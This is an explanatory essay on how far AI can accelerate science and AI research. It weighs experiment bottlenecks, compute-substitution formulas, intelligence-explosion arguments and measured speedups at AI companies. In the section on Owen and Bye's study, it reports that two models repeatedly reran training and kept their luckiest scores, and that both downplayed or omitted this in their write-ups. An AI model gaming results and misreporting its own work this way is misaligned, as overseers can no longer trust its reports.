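where *d* is the difference in recovery rates and *q* is their average. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 percent, the trial needs about 1,600 patients in each half. If it raises recovery to 90 percent, about 21 are enough. Better drugs therefore make trials much smaller, cheaper and easier to fill, though the wait for each patient's result remains.

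He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and argues that two would have been reasonable. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers and recorded 170 infections. Twice as many volunteers would have produced that number in about half the time. But the American regulator also wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their second dose, which came three weeks after the first, and adding volunteers could not have shortened that. Approval in two months would have meant accepting less evidence about side effects, which may have been worth it in a pandemic but would be harder to justify for a wrinkle drug.

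Amodei expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish and to need a few attempts, which fits into 5 to 10 years. Critics have called this forecast both too optimistic and too cautious. The Asimov Press essay that discusses the plant gene in *E. coli* was a response to him. If biologists can't tell whether a bacterium will make one protein, a few attempts may not be enough. Teslo's argument about regulation also applies, though Amodei agrees that bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay. Another critic thought him too cautious because he gives no reason why AI would stop improving at roughly the level of the best humans. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

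### Laboratories run by AI

AI systems have begun to run laboratories, so there is now some evidence about the gains. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of making a test protein fell by 40 percent, from $698 a gram with the best earlier recipe to $422. GPT-5 had beaten the earlier recipe after three rounds, which took two months.

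Each round of experiments took about three weeks, even with robots running thousands of reactions side by side. Most of the gain came from this parallel work, and a model that thought a thousand times faster would still have had to wait for the plates. The study covered a single protein, and people still prepared the chemicals and improved the procedures. It compared the results with an earlier published recipe, not with the work of human scientists who had the same robots, so it doesn't show how much the model's choices contributed.

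Two months earlier, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had described a larger gain with less automation. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for inserting pieces of DNA into bacteria, and people carried out the experiments. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Bacteria grow overnight, so each attempt took days, while a clinical trial takes years.

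Changing the apparatus can produce data faster even when the chemical reactions take just as long. Researchers at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that their automated laboratory collected at least ten times as much data as before. The older version mixed some chemicals, waited up to an hour for them to react, and then measured the result. The new one keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a narrow channel and takes a reading every half second.

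Fast experiments are of little use if the machine misinterprets the results. In 2023 researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials, many of them new, in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, because its software had misidentified known ones as new.

### When the experiments are computations

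AI research ought to be the field that most favors a fast thinker, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model with it and sees whether the model improves.

Those experiments still use chips and time, and the largest training runs last for months. If computing is scarce, even a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips assigned to Astra-type experiments fell by 59 percent. Researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving other work onto the free chips, which suggests they had plenty of experiments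 waiting.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of limit. Let *L* be the amount of thinking, *K* the amount of computing, and *Y* the pace of progress, each set to 1 at today's level. The *constant-elasticity* formula is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs replace each other poorly, and if computing is fixed, even unlimited thinking raises progress only to a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*LK*), which has no ceiling.

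Take ρ = −0.4, and let the amount of thinking grow a thousandfold while computing stays the same. Then *L*^ρ is about 0.063, and

*Y* = (0.032 + 0.5)^(−2.5) ≈ 4.9.

A thousand times as much thought makes progress about five times as fast. A further thousandfold increase adds little:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
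| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The research group Epoch AI used a figure close to −0.4, from a study of labour and machinery in American factories. Epoch argued that bottlenecks this strong would stop a *software intelligence explosion* before efficiency had improved tenfold. In such an explosion, AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra hardware. Epoch added that nobody had a good estimate of the figure for AI research.

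### Replies to the bottleneck argument

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replied that the factory studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changed by about a factor of two, whereas the argument extends them to factors of thousands or more. The studies also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one in their company.

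Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, but better software reduces the computing each one needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to full size are informative. Davidson replies that the number of those the world could run fell over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow.

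A commenter objected to the formula itself, using the example of a world with all of today's computing but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. With ρ at −0.4, the formula would predict that no number of superintelligences could make research go more than about six times as fast as Bob, which is absurd, because today's companies are already far faster than that. The example shows that the ceiling depends heavily on where the calculation starts, but not that there is no ceiling.

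Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited computing power would hardly slow an intelligence explosion at first but may stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient in less than a year without new hardware.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a different limit, which is that good ideas get harder to find. It uses a number *r* for how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips, so each doubling takes

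2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress fizzles out, though only after a roughly 30-fold improvement in a bit less than a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the process speeds up until it reaches some physical limit. Everything depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. For image recognition the central estimate was 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.4.

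Forethought replies briefly on computing and training time. Algorithms have long been making experiments and training runs more efficient, so a faster researcher could shorten both. Researchers at Epoch AI are less convinced, estimating that computing makes up about two thirds of what goes into AI research. Even with ρ at zero, fixed computing would then cut the effective value of *r* to a third, which puts all their estimates of *r* below 1. They also distrust the data. For instance, counting published papers is a poor measure of effort when researchers borrow ideas from image recognition to build language models.

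They conclude that the debate needs experiments more than it needs further modelling. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much less those with smaller budgets discovered, or test whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. This would be expensive, because checking an idea at full size takes a full-sized training run.

### How much AI research AI now does

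In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often AI agents in its own laboratories completed research tasks without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

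Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

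Amdahl's law applies here too. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast overall. Thomas Kwa similarly calculates that if other work takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double the researcher's output.

The ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said his main idea started to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

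In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) looked at ideas more directly by asking two models to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. After adjusting for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

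Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. Fable 5 described this as fishing in its notes but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably read the paper on the human method still failed to match it. The models lacked good ideas and the skill to carry out an idea they already knew. Waiting did not hold them back, because the experiments in this test were quick and there were thousands of dollars' worth of them. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

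### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look at a whole company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and thezvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause this, and thinks that most of the current acceleration comes from AI.

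The number is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

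According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. With a twelvefold gain for people and a twofold gain for the company, Amdahl's law gives a *p* of about 0.55, which would mean that AI has sped up only about half of what determines the company's pace. In the constant-elasticity formula, the same two numbers give a ρ of about −0.8 and a ceiling of about 2.4 on the company's speedup, which would be evidence against an explosion.

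Neither calculation deserves much weight. People are poor judges of their own productivity. The two figures also cover different models, since the twelvefold one comes from informal polls about a recent model and the twofold one covers a year in which employees mostly used weaker models. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or ideas over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

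Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical of the companies' figures. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had predicted. He also argues that real work is messier than the tests behind these figures. His evidence is compatible with METR's, because agents that fail at long projects can still save their users a lot of time on short ones.

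### From superintelligence to new technology

Suppose a superintelligence exists and somebody asks it for a new technology. The time it takes is roughly

*T* = (human thinking time / *s*) + (rounds of experiment × time per round) + construction.

A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human can do ten years of human thinking in less than nine hours. Making it another ten times faster saves about eight of those hours. The middle term is usually far larger. A *round* here means any number of experiments that can run side by side, so only a new round has to wait for earlier results.

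| Time per round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (many chemical reactions) | 3 days | 10 days | 1 month |
| Three weeks (the Ginkgo laboratory) | 2 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| One year (Amodei's figure for a drug) | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Three years (a mouse's lifetime) | 9 years | 30 years | 90 years |

The scenario Kelly mocked, with designed proteins in hours and working devices in days, belongs in the top left corner because it requires chemistry that reacts quickly and designs that work almost at once. Amodei's forecast is in the third row, between 3 and 10 rounds. Someone who thinks ageing can be understood only by watching animals grow old, one hypothesis after another, would pick the bottom row and expect to wait most of a century.

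These forecasters could agree on how fast the machine thinks and still produce forecasts that differ by a factor of thousands. They disagree about how many rounds of experiments a better thinker can skip, and how often a quick test can replace a slow one. Intelligence affects both, so a machine that thinks better may matter more than one that only thinks faster. For example, if better theories cut ten year-long rounds to three, they save seven years.

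How capable the machine will be depends partly on whether computing holds back AI research. If it does, the same machine may have to plan every round of experiments. If AI research speeds itself up instead, a much more capable successor may soon take over from the machine that planned the first round, and it could cancel half of the later experiments.

Construction can take longer than any other step. Software needs almost none, so a better algorithm could be in use on the day somebody finds it, but a drug needs a factory and a new collider needs a tunnel. A superintelligence might design machines that build factories and tunnels faster, but somebody would first have to build those machines using existing factories.
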